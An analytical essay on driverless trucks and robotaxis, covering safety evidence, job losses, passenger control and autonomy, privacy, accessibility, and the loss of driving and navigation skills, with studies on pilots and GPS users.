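A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as a family car, so at the same speed it has about 20 times the kinetic energy. Federal brake standards allow a typical loaded tractor about 250 feet to stop from 60 mph, not counting the distance it travels before braking begins.

Companies reply that an ADS notices trouble sooner. At 60 mph a truck covers 88 feet every second, so braking one second earlier would save more than a third of that stopping distance. Aurora claims in its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that its sensors can see through dense dust at twice the range of cameras. If so, they offer a real advantage over a human driver in dusty West Texas. But better sensors only help when the software interprets the data correctly. Waymo's software failed to do this at closed freeway lanes, and a truck that made the same mistake would do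 far more damage.

The lack of evidence is a better objection than the trucks' weight. To show that it beat even the human benchmark for city cars, a truck company would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Aurora's 250,000 miles are less than 2 percent of that. The Truck Safety Coalition, which represents crash victims and their families, told FMCSA that no technology this revolutionary had ever received such a "hall pass" on so little information. OOIDA complains that mostly voluntary reporting leaves truckers uninformed. Federal rules do require companies to report crashes, but not mileage.

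Waiting for better evidence might not take long. If 200 trucks each made eight 1,000-mile trips a week, as Aurora hopes, they would cover 14 million miles in about nine weeks. No federal rule requires a pause, but Aurora could hold its fleet at 200 for that long, publish the mileage and every serious crash, and then expand. Even if the trucks made half as many trips, the delay would be short for a company planning to run 30,000 of them.

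### Truck-driving jobs

People who worry about lost jobs often point out that the United States has two or three million truck drivers. The labour economists Gittleman and Monaco (2020) argue in *Truck-Driving Jobs: Are They Headed for Rapid Elimination?* that this number is badly misleading, because it includes people who drive delivery vans and cement mixers, and because many drivers spend much of their time on work that an ADS can't do. Automation mainly threatens long-haul jobs, of which they count 300,000 to 400,000.

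Long-haul driving jobs won't all go at once, because the losses depend on where automated trucks can run. *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (Mohan and Vaishnav, 2022) uses a federal survey of shipments and assumes that automated trucks would drive on the freeways while humans handled the streets at either end. Automation would affect up to 94 percent of long-haul working hours if the trucks could run everywhere in all weather, but about 10 percent if they stayed in the southern states where companies were testing them.

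Aurora's targets give a rough idea of how quickly driverless trucks could take over drivers' work. If 30,000 of its trucks are running by 2030, and each makes eight trips a week where a human driver makes three, they would do the long-haul work of about 80,000 people. That is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the jobs Gittleman and Monaco consider most exposed. I would treat this as an upper estimate because it assumes both of Aurora's forecasts are correct.

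Some of the displaced drivers could move to local work. Value Truck, a carrier that has signed up with Aurora, says the arrangement will free its drivers for local freight. Many long-haul drivers would welcome local work because they could sleep at home. But keeping a carrier's current drivers doesn't guarantee work for those it would otherwise have hired. Cheaper long-distance freight might also create more local deliveries. Even so, a driver in El Paso who loses a long-haul job might not find a local one that pays as well.

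### A human in the cab

The Teamsters, one of the largest American unions, want the law to require a person on board. In 2025 they backed a Nevada bill, SB 395, that would have required a trained safety operator behind the wheel of every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. Hayek reports that it passed the state senate and failed in the assembly. California's legislature passed similar bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

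Peter Finn, a Teamsters leader, defended the Nevada bill by saying that the technology was dangerous and would replace union members. If the requirement is meant to ensure safety, it should end once the trucks have a good enough record, but if it is meant to protect jobs, it should stay however safe the trucks become. In that case, its supporters should compare it with other ways of helping drivers, such as retraining or payments to those who lose work.

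The operator would have the same trouble staying alert as safety drivers in cars. A professional would still catch some errors, which matters most while the trucks have driven few miles. Keeping an operator would also be expensive. Time at the controls counts as driving under the hours-of-service rules, so the truck would have to stop when its operator reached 11 hours, and the trip to Phoenix would take 27 hours again.

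An attendant who wasn't expected to take over the driving would still be useful. They could sleep while the truck drove, then put out triangles, tighten a strap or talk to the police when it stopped. The carrier would keep most of the time it saved but would still pay someone's wages, which may be worth it for a load of steel pipe.

### Sleeping through the drive

No American robotaxi company offered trips of several hundred miles in December 2026, so the case for passengers is mostly about the future.

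Overnight trips are probably the most attractive part of driverless long-distance travel. Somebody who left Fort Worth at 10 p.m. would reach El Paso, 600 miles away, at about 6:15 a.m. local time, having slept for most of the way. A flight takes less than two hours, but getting to and from the airports and waiting to board can bring the total to four or five, and the passenger is awake throughout. The car also leaves when the passenger is ready and goes to the door.

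Sleeping through the drive works less well for the 300 miles from San Antonio to McKinney. A traveller who left at 11 p.m. would arrive at 4 a.m., without enough sleep and too early to do anything useful. The car could drive more slowly, since a sleeping passenger is in no hurry. At 50 mph the trip would take six hours, and the car would use about 40 percent less energy to overcome air resistance than at 65 mph. But a car doing 50 among much faster trucks would create a new danger.

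During the day, the same trip competes more directly with a short flight. Five hours in a car isn't much longer than an hour in the air plus about three on the ground, and the passenger can work for most of the drive. Replacing the flight might not save fuel, though. One person in a petrol car may well burn more than their share of the fuel in a full aeroplane, while three people in an electric car would almost certainly use less energy each.

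The simplest argument for driverless long-distance travel is driver fatigue. Hours-of-service rules don't apply to private motorists, who may drive all night after a full day's work. A car that drove itself safely would protect them and everyone they might have hit. It would also let people make long journeys that their age, eyesight or health prevents them from driving themselves.

### Households with a chauffeur

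These benefits would also put more cars on the road. To find out how many more miles people would travel, Mustapha Harb and his colleagues gave households chauffeurs, on the theory that a chauffeur would affect their lives much as a self-driving car would.

*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each household had 60 hours of free chauffeur service in one week and could also send the chauffeur out alone. The researchers tracked the participants' travel that week and in the weeks before and after. Vehicle miles rose by 83 percent, with especially large increases in evening and longer trips.

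Thirteen people is a very small sample, so the follow-up matters more. In *Glimpse of the Future*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) provided chauffeurs to 43 households in the Sacramento region, 34 for one week and nine for two weeks. They chose households that differed in income, location and how much they usually drove.

| Measure | Change with a chauffeur |
|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | +60% |
| All trips | +25% |
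| Public transport trips | −70% |
| Ride-hailing trips | −55% |
| Cycling trips | −38% |
| Walking trips | −10% |

For every 100 miles the households' cars had covered before, they covered 160 with a chauffeur. Over 30 of the 60 extra miles, and 85 percent of the extra trips, were effectively empty, with only the chauffeur in the car. The household members made only about 4 percent more trips. Most of the change came from sending the car on errands and using it instead of the bus.

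The largest percentage increases came from households that had driven little and from those with members who found it hard to get around. For someone who can't drive, extra miles are much of the benefit of a self-driving car, so it would be odd to count all of them as a drawback, though miles driven with no one in the car are harder to justify.

The experiments probably exaggerate some effects. The chauffeur was free and a novelty, and people may have saved up errands for the week. A chauffeur can also carry shopping to the door, which a car can't. Other effects had no time to appear in a one-week trial. For example, people who could sleep or work on the way might eventually move much further from their jobs. The chauffeurs also had limited hours and needed sleep, so they were a poor substitute for a car that can drive through the night. The results are good evidence that household travel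 would rise, but weaker evidence of how much, and they provide little evidence about 600-mile trips.

### Traffic, energy and the last coach

Extra miles matter most on roads that are already full. Losing time in traffic discourages some people from driving at rush hour. Passengers who can answer email on the way lose less, so they have less reason to avoid rush hour, but their cars take up just as much road and delay everyone else just as long.

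Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016) estimated in *Help or hindrance?* that automation might cut the energy used by road transport by nearly half or nearly double it. Smoother driving, smaller cars and vehicles travelling close together would save energy, while higher speeds would use more, as would the extra trips people make when travel is cheaper and easier. Much of the saving depends on how companies and governments use the technology, but people will travel more without any encouragement.

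Trains and coaches could suffer even if most of their passengers stayed. Suppose a coach runs every hour with 30 passengers and needs 25 to cover its costs. If ten of them switch to driverless cars, the company may cut the service to one coach every two hours. Some of the remaining passengers then find it too inconvenient and leave as well, and those who still take the coach are mostly people who can't afford to travel by driverless car. Rural bus services have declined in much this way since private cars became common.

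Coach companies could automate too, but they would gain less. A coach driver's wages add little to each ticket because 30 passengers share them, whereas only one or two people pay a taxi driver's wages. Removing drivers therefore makes small vehicles cheaper relative to large ones. A per-mile charge, higher on busy roads and for empty cars, would offset part of that advantage and could help pay for the coaches. The charge would be much easier to introduce before people come to rely on sending empty cars home.

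## What travellers control when they no longer drive

Someone who sleeps in a driverless car from Fort Worth to El Paso doesn't control the steering and probably doesn't want to. They still choose the destination and departure time, which most people care about more than the choice of lane.

Travellers can have four kinds of control. They can handle the vehicle by steering, braking and accelerating. They can choose how it drives, including its speed and how much room it gives cyclists. They can choose where and when to go. They can also stop the journey and get out. The table shows who has each kind of control on four types of trip.

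| Control | Own car | Taxi with a driver | Robotaxi | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the vehicle | Traveller | Driver | ADS | Train driver |
| How it drives | Traveller | Driver, who may take requests | Company's software | Railway |
| Where and when to go | Traveller | Traveller, if the driver agrees | Traveller, within the company's area and hours | Traveller, among the stations and departures |
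| Stopping and getting out | Traveller | Traveller asks, driver picks the spot | Traveller asks, ADS picks the spot | Usually at the next station |

### Control and autonomy

Controlling a car is different from having autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. A man who drives two hours a day to a job he hates, because there is no other work nearby, controls his car completely but gets little autonomy from it. A blind woman who takes a robotaxi to choir practice controls much less, but she is going where she wants.

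In *Autonomy and Automobility*, the philosopher Loren Lomasky (1997) argues that cars are good for people because they serve autonomy. On this view, an autonomous person has aims and directs their own actions towards them, and a car extends how far they can do this. Before cars, most people had to live near their work or on a commuter railway line. Drivers could choose a home and a job separately, and could leave a bad employer without moving house. They could also get to know places in a way that train passengers couldn't, because a train makes few stops and always follows the same route. Lomasky concludes that critics of the car must show that its disadvantages outweigh both its everyday usefulness and the value of free movement.

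Lomasky's argument is weaker where it treats long commutes as evidence of what people want, because some commuters live far from work only because they can't afford to live closer. But Lomasky is right that being able to go where one likes matters a great deal, and nearly all of the argument depends on choosing where and when to go, with very little depending on steering. A driverless car that could go anywhere would offer that choice about as well as an ordinary car, and would extend it to people who can't drive. A car restricted to a company's service area would bring back some of the limits of rail travel.

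In *The Ethics of Driverless Cars*, McBride sees the machine as gaining autonomy and the person inside as becoming an object to be moved from place to place. This confuses two meanings of "autonomy". An autonomous car drives without help but has no aims of its own, and a passenger who chose the destination is not just an object being moved. McBride's description fits better when the passenger wants to change the trip and can't.

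Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, separate three things that people may mean by autonomy on the road: making their own driving decisions, pursuing a good life through travel, and having a say in public decisions about transport. They argue that the first two conflict. Making driving decisions requires a car that shares control with its driver. The wider benefits of travel require full automation, because people who can't drive are poorly suited to sharing control, and nobody can sleep or work if they may have to take over.

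The conflict exists in a robotaxi, but a private car could avoid much of it. If a car had a steering wheel and a Level 4 ADS, its owner could decide before each trip whether to drive, and the car would never have to hand over control at 65 miles per hour.

The third kind of autonomy matters most for how the car drives, because speed and distance affect people outside it. Santoni de Sio and Fossa discuss unavoidable crashes, where some philosophers would let passengers choose in advance whom the car protects. Thousands of such choices might put cyclists or old people at greater risk without giving them any say, which suggests that a public body should decide. The same applies to ordinary matters, such as how fast to pass a school. At present the company decides these within traffic law, so neither passengers nor the public have much say.

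### The controls that companies offer

Robotaxi companies let passengers stop the car or send it somewhere else, but not choose how it drives. An older version of Waymo's help page says that riders can set the cabin temperature anywhere between 59 and 83 degrees, but they can't set the speed.

According to Waymo's *In-car features*, a rider can end a trip early by tapping "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car then looks for a safe place to stop. Riders can also call support. In the newer Ojai cars, they can ask Google's AI assistant, Gemini, to pull over, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026). Waymo's Jaguars have a steering wheel, but PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* reports that the ride stops if anyone touches the controls or sits in the driver's seat.

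Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. The company's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) lists a "Pull Over" button on the screen and an emergency STOP button in the ceiling that ends the ride and connects the passenger to support. If neither works, or in immediate danger, the passenger can pull the door lever all the way up, and the car will stop in its lane or, at high speed, may pull over instead. Passengers can change the destination only in the phone app, so they can't change it if their phone's battery is dead.

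A passenger under stress may not manage to use the passenger controls in a driverless car. In January 2025 The Guardian reported that a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, had driven in circles around a car park while its passenger, Mike Johns, was trying to catch a flight. He called support from the moving car and complained that he couldn't get out. In that situation, a large physical button would help more than a menu option.

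### Four journeys that need to change

Suppose a passenger in a driverless car on a freeway sees an injured motorcyclist lying on the shoulder and asks the car to pull over. Tesla warns that this may take longer on a highway. At 65 miles per hour, a car that needs a minute to find a safe place will stop more than a mile past the motorcyclist. The passenger can still call 911, which is often the most useful thing to do. But a motorcyclist who is bleeding heavily needs help at once, and the passenger would be too far away to give it in time. A taxi driver who was told that someone was hurt could have pulled in within a few hundred yards.

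Suppose the passenger is taking a seriously ill friend to a hospital ten miles away. A human driver might go 80 miles per hour instead of 65, but this would save less than two minutes and endanger other people. The passenger therefore loses little if the car doesn't speed, especially since they can look after the friend instead of watching the road.

Tesla requires everyone in a Cybercab to stay belted, and its *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) says the car is designed to park if a passenger's belt comes undone. Someone who unbuckled to help a friend breathe on the way to the hospital might stop the car. Tesla's robotaxi service also doesn't accept children under 13, so a parent couldn't use it to take a sick toddler to the hospital.

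Passengers have already faced the third situation, a threat from somebody outside the car. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* describes several incidents. Waymo replied that riders can call 911 through the app, speak to support, change their destination or ask the car to pull over. These options may help if someone is following the car, but they help much less if someone is standing in front of it, because the car will stop, as it should, and pulling over would make things worse.

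A human driver could reverse away from a man blocking the car, or edge forward until he moved. Letting passengers override the car's safety limits would be dangerous, since an angry passenger could use the car to threaten somebody else. A safer option would be an alarm that made the car search for any clear way out, including backwards. The locked doors already give some protection, and there is no driver who might threaten the passengers.

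In the fourth case, the car won't go where the passenger wants. Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026) reports that Sam Schwartz's Waymo stopped before reaching his destination in May 2026, and a support worker told him to request another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". Schwartz had to walk back to his hotel with his wife, who has trouble walking long distances. Waymo refunded the fare and said it had put a restriction in place after learning of a planned protest. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?* relays the same story.

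Avoiding a protest may have been sensible, but a taxi driver could have explained the problem, tried another street, or taken the couple back to the hotel. A refund is little use to someone who can't walk far, and Waymo could also have offered to take them back.

### Taxi passengers don't steer either

Taxi and train passengers don't steer, and nobody thinks they have lost their autonomy. Lomasky says that taking the bus is no sign of a deficiency. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that travellers must steer to be autonomous, but it doesn't settle whether driverless travel reduces their autonomy.

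A taxi passenger can tell the driver "my mother has collapsed", and the driver can decide that this justifies a detour or an illegal stop. A robotaxi has no button for such an emergency, and its passenger can appeal only to a support worker, who may agree completely but have no way to make the car take the detour or stop.

Drivers can also be persuaded to act wrongly, or refuse to do what they should. Some illegally refuse to carry guide dogs, and some harass their passengers. For a blind traveller whom three drivers have refused to pick up, a driverless car they can board with their dog is a considerable improvement.

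One company may also control a very large number of journeys. If one taxi driver won't go near a protest, another might, but when Waymo closes a street to its cars, the whole fleet avoids it. When Waymo withdrew from freeways in November, it changed the routes of all its riders at once. It had good safety reasons, but a company could change routes just as easily for worse ones. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, gives the example of a car that takes its passengers past particular shops because the shops have paid. A driver can ignore a navigation app's bad suggestion, but a driverless car follows it, and the passenger may never notice.

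Fossa suggests letting passengers set their own route preferences, but points out that settings can't cover every situation. Somebody may want to avoid a neighbourhood at night but still go through it to reach a hospital. Cities may also have reasons to overrule individual choices, for example to reduce congestion. A public rule is less worrying than a private one, because people can see it and vote against the politicians who made it.

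Railways also control thousands of journeys, but they publish their timetables, and a passenger who dislikes the timetable can often drive instead. The comparison with railways is weaker if driverless services replace private cars, because travellers can then no longer choose to drive.

### Buying a car without a wheel

A private owner should have more control than a taxi passenger, since the car is always available and nobody else can book it. But an owner's control can still be very limited, as it is with the Cybercab.

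On 13 November 2026, Tesla invited some customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription", according to The Straits Times' *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab robotaxi for personal use* (2026). Over five years that comes to about $47,900, before tax, insurance and charging. Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for ‘select’ customers* reports that privately owned Cybercabs will work only in "supported service areas", the same areas where Tesla runs its robotaxis.

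According to the order page quoted in International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026), the car needs both a subscription and regular maintenance to operate, so an owner whose subscription ends can't use it at all. Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To “Select Customers” For Personal Use* (2026) cites the Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt's summary of the other terms. Owners can't use the car commercially or have its windows tinted except through Tesla or a provider it has authorised. After three or more safety "strikeouts", Tesla suspends the owner for a week, and the car may not run during that time.

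Merritt also says that owners can move the car with touchscreen controls at up to 2 mph. At that speed a mile would take half an hour, so the controls are only useful for short moves, such as getting out of a garage. Two riders found the on-screen joystick in Tesla's robotaxis, but neither could make the car move, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*.

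Tesla's service doesn't cover the stretch between San Antonio and Dallas, so someone who moved from one city to the other would have to transport their Cybercab by lorry. If an ordinary car loses its driver assistance, its owner can still drive it.

The limits may loosen. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the car will be available across the United States as regulators approve it, and that the monthly fee is too high. But Tesla could also shrink the service area later, as Waymo did when it stopped using freeways. A fair contract would promise a minimum area and a partial refund if Tesla reduced it.

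Automation itself doesn't require any of this. Freedom Bunker quotes Electrek's Fred Lambert, who asked why Tesla Model Y owners who have paid for its driving software can't use it unsupervised in the same areas as the Cybercab, which has the same computer. Those owners would still have a steering wheel for the rest of the trip.

### What the car records

A driverless service needs to have each passenger's pick-up and drop-off locations. Over a year, a record of these can reveal a person's doctor, church, workplace and lovers. A conventional taxi driver may remember a passenger for a day or two, but an app-based service can keep its records much longer, whether or not a human drives the car. Bassett and Jones (2019), in *Automobility, Autonomy, and Communication*, treat this as a tension between the freedom a self-driving car offers and the privacy its passengers may lose.

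The cabin is less private too. Tesla uses a camera to check who is in a Cybercab during the ride, and afterwards to look for rubbish and lost property. Support staff may access the camera when they speak to a passenger. When a passenger asks for help or the car detects a safety event, the microphone sends audio linked to the passenger's account, and an operator may review a short recording. Lights on the screen show when the camera and microphone are on. Passengers can choose to share further camera data with Tesla, which says it doesn't link that data to their accounts.

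Some of this helps the passenger. Someone who has fainted can't press a button, and a recording could help police find the man who blocked the car. It is harder to justify keeping a detailed history of trips after the company has settled the bill and any complaints.

Privacy matters for autonomy because people behave differently when they think someone is watching. A teenager who wants to visit a clinic, or an employee meeting a union organiser, may not go if a company will have a record of the trip. Many new private cars also collect location data, so driving oneself is no longer a reliable way to avoid leaving a record. But most people can still walk, cycle or pay cash for a bus, and it would be a loss if those options disappeared.

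### Travel for people who can't drive

Someone who has never been able to drive loses no control over driving by using a driverless car, and may gain a great deal of control over where and when they go. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that people who can't travel independently have worse access to work, education, medical care and friends. Relatives can give lifts, but a blind man who wants his sister to drive him to a bar at ten at night has to explain his plans to her. He can take a robotaxi without telling her.

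He also has to find the car and know when he has arrived. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes sound and vibration directions to the car, a chime the car can play, and an app button that sounds the car's horn. Passengers can choose a full spoken account of the trip, and the app gives directions from the car to their final destination. Riders who find walking difficult can ask for pick-ups that involve less of it.

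Wheelchair users gain less from a car like the Cybercab. Tesla has promoted it as a way to make travel easier for disabled people, according to Mint's *Tesla's $29,990 Cybercab orders open for select buyers* (2026), but its guide says only that the boot can hold one small folded wheelchair. Wheelchair users who can't move to a seat can't use the car, and others may still need help folding the chair and lifting it in. Taxi drivers often do this and also walk unsteady passengers to the door.

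Removing the driver helps people whose disabilities stop them from driving more than people whose disabilities make it hard to get in and out of a vehicle. Companies could add ramps or send an attendant on request, but both cost money. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that the promised benefits are unlikely if manufacturers design mainly for wealthy, able-bodied customers.

### Giving up the keys

Older people who stop driving are more likely to be depressed. Chihuri and colleagues (2016), in *Driving Cessation and Health Outcomes in Older Adults*, combined five studies and found that the odds of depressive symptoms were 1.91 times as high among those who had stopped (95 percent confidence interval, 1.61 to 2.27). If 10 percent of older drivers had such symptoms, about 17 or 18 percent of former drivers would have them.

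Illness may explain part of the link between giving up driving and depression. A stroke or failing eyesight can cause both, and adjusting for health can't fully separate the effects of illness from those of giving up driving. But losing the car probably does some harm itself, particularly in a suburb with no bus.

Giving up driving could harm people because they lose the driving itself or because they lose the trips. If the loss of trips causes the harm, lifts should help. Fonda, Wallace and Herzog (2001), in *Changes in Driving Patterns and Worsening Depressive Symptoms Among Older Adults*, found that having a spouse who could drive did not reduce the risk of these symptoms getting worse for people who had stopped driving. They might miss being the driver, or they might miss going out alone, without having to ask for a lift, wait for it and fit in with someone else's plans.

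Windsor and colleagues (2007) followed older Australians and found that a reduced sense of control explained part of the rise in depressive symptoms after people stopped driving. They measured people's sense of control over their lives, which could fall because they can no longer steer a car or because they can no longer decide to visit a friend that afternoon.

Driverless cars could help separate the effects of losing mobility from those of losing control of the car, because they would restore only mobility. Researchers could offer a year of free driverless rides to half of a group of people who had recently stopped driving, then compare the two halves' trips and symptoms of depression. If the people offered rides went out as much as they had when they drove and were less depressed than the others, lost mobility probably caused much of the depression. If they went out as much but were no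 less depressed, they may have missed driving itself.

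## Driving as a skill and an experience

People who say they would miss driving may mean different things. Some enjoy it. Others value doing something difficult well, or think driving makes them notice places and other people. Some want to be able to drive in case the automation fails. People often treat these as a single claim, but each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
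|---|---|---|
| Driving is enjoyable | People keep driving when a safe car would do it for them | They hand over the driving as soon as they can |
| Driving exercises a skill | Drivers go on improving with practice and care about it | After a year or two, practice makes hardly any difference |
| Driving makes people attend to places and to one another | Drivers know their routes better than passengers do, and learn to cooperate with strangers | Passengers learn as much, or traffic mostly makes drivers angry |
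| Keeping the skill protects people when systems fail | People in practice cope better with failures | Failures happen too fast, or the car has no controls |

A retired rally driver may be highly skilled and bored on the freeway, while a bad driver may love every mile.

### Why people drive

In *Car use* (2005), the psychologist Linda Steg reports two Dutch studies of what attracts people to cars. In the first (from 1997), 185 licence holders rated 33 attractive features of car use from 1 to 5. Most groups gave about 3.9 to independence, which included always having the car available and choosing one's own route. Practical advantages, such as carrying luggage, scored about 3.5. Prestige, self-expression and the thrill of driving scored only a little over 2.

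Most of that independence doesn't depend on steering the car, but people may understate the thrill of driving. An earlier study, *Instrumental reasoned and symbolic affective motives using motor car*, found that people express emotional and symbolic motives more readily when they can't easily tell what the researchers want to learn. Steg also asked people how their family, friends or colleagues saw them. Of the 181 who answered, 56 percent said they were seen as "a true car lover" or as someone who loves driving but could do without a car, and 14 percent as someone who dislikes or hates driving.

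In a second study, in 1999, Steg asked 113 rush-hour commuters around Rotterdam how often they drove to work. The best predictor was how their friends, family and colleagues travelled, which accounted for 16 percent of the variation. People also drove more if their families expected it, if they found driving less stressful, and if they compared their way of travelling with other people's and thought that driving suited them better. Together these accounted for 28 percent. Neither the practical advantages of driving nor the pleasure of it added anything significant.

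Steg concludes that people drive partly because they love driving, but her results for commuters support only the narrower claim that social pressure and low stress matter. The apparent social effect may partly reflect a shared workplace, because colleagues will all drive to one that has no railway station, whatever they think of one another. The commuters didn't enjoy the drive much. Those aged 30 or under rated its pleasure at 3.2 out of 5, and the older groups rated it between 2.6 and 2.8, slightly below neutral.

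If people drive to work mainly because everyone else does, many may stop once their colleagues stop. A better test of enjoyment would be to give people a car with both a steering wheel and a Level 4 ADS and record when they choose to drive.

### Crawford's argument

In *Why We Drive* (2020), the philosopher and mechanic Matthew Crawford presents driverless cars as part of a wider change in which "the demands of competence give way to a promise of safety and convenience" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *Cultivating the Skills that Freedom Requires in Matthew Crawford’s Why We Drive*, 2020). His defence of driving doesn't depend on how many people like it, and it has roughly five steps.

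1. Using a skill is a good in itself. Crawford borrows Nietzsche's idea that joy is the feeling of one's powers expanding, according to Mars Hill Audio (2021).
2. Automation wears the skill away. When machines take over the space for intelligent action, he writes, "our intelligence erodes, leading to demands for further automation" (CAR magazine's *Review of Why We Drive by Matthew Crawford* has the passage).
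3. Engineers overlook what people already do well. In a sentence quoted by Philanthropy Daily, Crawford says they often try to fix a problem that ordinary people have solved through "skill and intelligence".
4. Driving is one of the last activities that keep people's attention on the world in front of them. Technology companies want self-driving cars because they would free that attention for sale, as a review published by LSE (2021) summarises the point.
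5. People who govern themselves at the wheel are also better placed to govern themselves politically, which includes deciding what kind of transport they will live with. The Claremont Review of Books treats this link as a main theme of the book.

The first step of Crawford's argument is appealing, but it applies to any skill. Someone who spends the five-hour ride from San Antonio to McKinney learning Italian also feels their powers expand. Crawford needs the later steps to show that driving is special. He could say that driving uses the body and has real consequences, and that most passengers will look at their phones instead of learning Italian. He would probably be right about the passengers, but many drivers look at their phones too.

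The second step leads to a testable prediction. The New Atlantis' *The End of History and the Fast Man* describes Crawford's example of warning systems. A driver who relies on an alarm may start listening for it instead of watching the road. The designers assumed that drivers were incompetent, and relying on the alarm gradually makes them so.

The fifth step is the least plausible as a causal claim. Many people who have never driven take part in politics, and showing that driving makes any difference would require comparing otherwise similar drivers and non-drivers.

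### A mountain road, a traffic jam and a tired driver

Crawford's argument is strongest for driving on a winding mountain road. The driver judges the grip, picks a speed for each bend, and feels at once whether the judgement was right. A passenger gets none of this, but can look at the valley. The driver can't safely do that for more than a moment, because driving requires close attention to the road, which is only a small part of the surroundings.

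Driving in heavy commuter traffic takes little skill. The car creeps forward and stops repeatedly, and nobody gets better at this after the first year. Drivers still have to deal with other people, such as by letting someone in from a side road or guessing that a van is about to pull out. Crawford's third step fits this well, because drivers merge all day without anyone directing them. However, traffic also makes people behave badly. A rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) liked that a robotaxi doesn't start competing with other drivers when one cuts in.

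The argument fails for an exhausted driver at 2 a.m. with a hundred miles still to go. The driver's abilities are declining, and the people in oncoming cars haven't agreed to the risk. CAR magazine reports that Crawford would rather put some of the engineering talent behind driverless cars into fighting distraction. That might work for phones, which a car could block, but not for tiredness. He could fairly reply that knowing when to stop is part of driving well, but tired people are poor judges of how tired they are, and they may have nowhere to sleep before they get home.

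A car with a steering wheel and a Level 4 ADS could let its owner drive the mountain road and sleep on the way back, which seems to solve the problem. Crawford can use his second step to object here too, because someone who drives only on clear mornings gets no practice in rain, on ice or in the dark, and may be dangerous when they have to drive in those conditions. Whether he is right depends on how quickly people lose the skill.

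### What pilots forget

Some of the best evidence comes from airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted serious errors.

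The 16 pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand. They rarely strayed off course, and their errors in speed and altitude looked more like rustiness than lost ability. Only two said they ever practised with all the aids off. The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and working out what had gone wrong.

| Task | Pilots who made a serious error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 |
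| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning a landing | 6 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Avoiding a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without an error. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates may keep their navigation skill, and that those who "set it and forget it" lose it.

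The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had always navigated by hand, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Some tasks were also simply hard. In the airspeed failure, for example, no instrument in the cockpit gave a reliable reading.

Manual control may be less durable than these results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that their accuracy differed significantly with practice and training. Its subtitle says that automation erodes fine motor skills. But long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so landing too rarely could produce the same result.

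None of these pilots had stopped flying. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that more closely resembles giving up driving. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months, and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

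Former drivers may show the same pattern. Someone who hasn't driven for a year can probably still steer and brake, but may be slower to realise that a child is about to step out from behind a bus. This is a guess, because recognising a road hazard isn't much like remembering the steps of an instrument approach, and four months is short compared with the rest of a person's life.

### Losing the way before losing the wheel

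Long before driverless cars arrived, many drivers stopped finding their own way and started following satellite navigation. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested how this affects people's spatial memory. They recruited 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, estimated how many hours each had used GPS, and had them find objects in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks.

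People who had used GPS more noticed fewer landmarks, drew worse maps of one maze, and relied less on remembering how places relate to each other. But the correlations were small, around −0.2, so GPS use accounted for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people. Nine of the 33 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance were significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, though many of the measures overlap.

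Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing maps (a correlation of −0.52), but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to −0.79. Several other measures showed no significant change.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS caused the decline, because heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower than light users did. This is a weak check, since people's self-ratings hardly matched how they did in the mazes, and on one test those who thought they had a good sense of direction did worse. Bad navigators could therefore have turned to GPS without realising they were bad. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) still described research on the question as scarce.

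Dahmani and Bohbot found that the hours people had spent driving did not correlate significantly with any measure of navigation. They treat this as a routine check, but it is their most important result for driverless cars because it counts against the claim that driving itself teaches people about places. People may learn about places by finding their own way, but probably not by steering while a voice gives directions.

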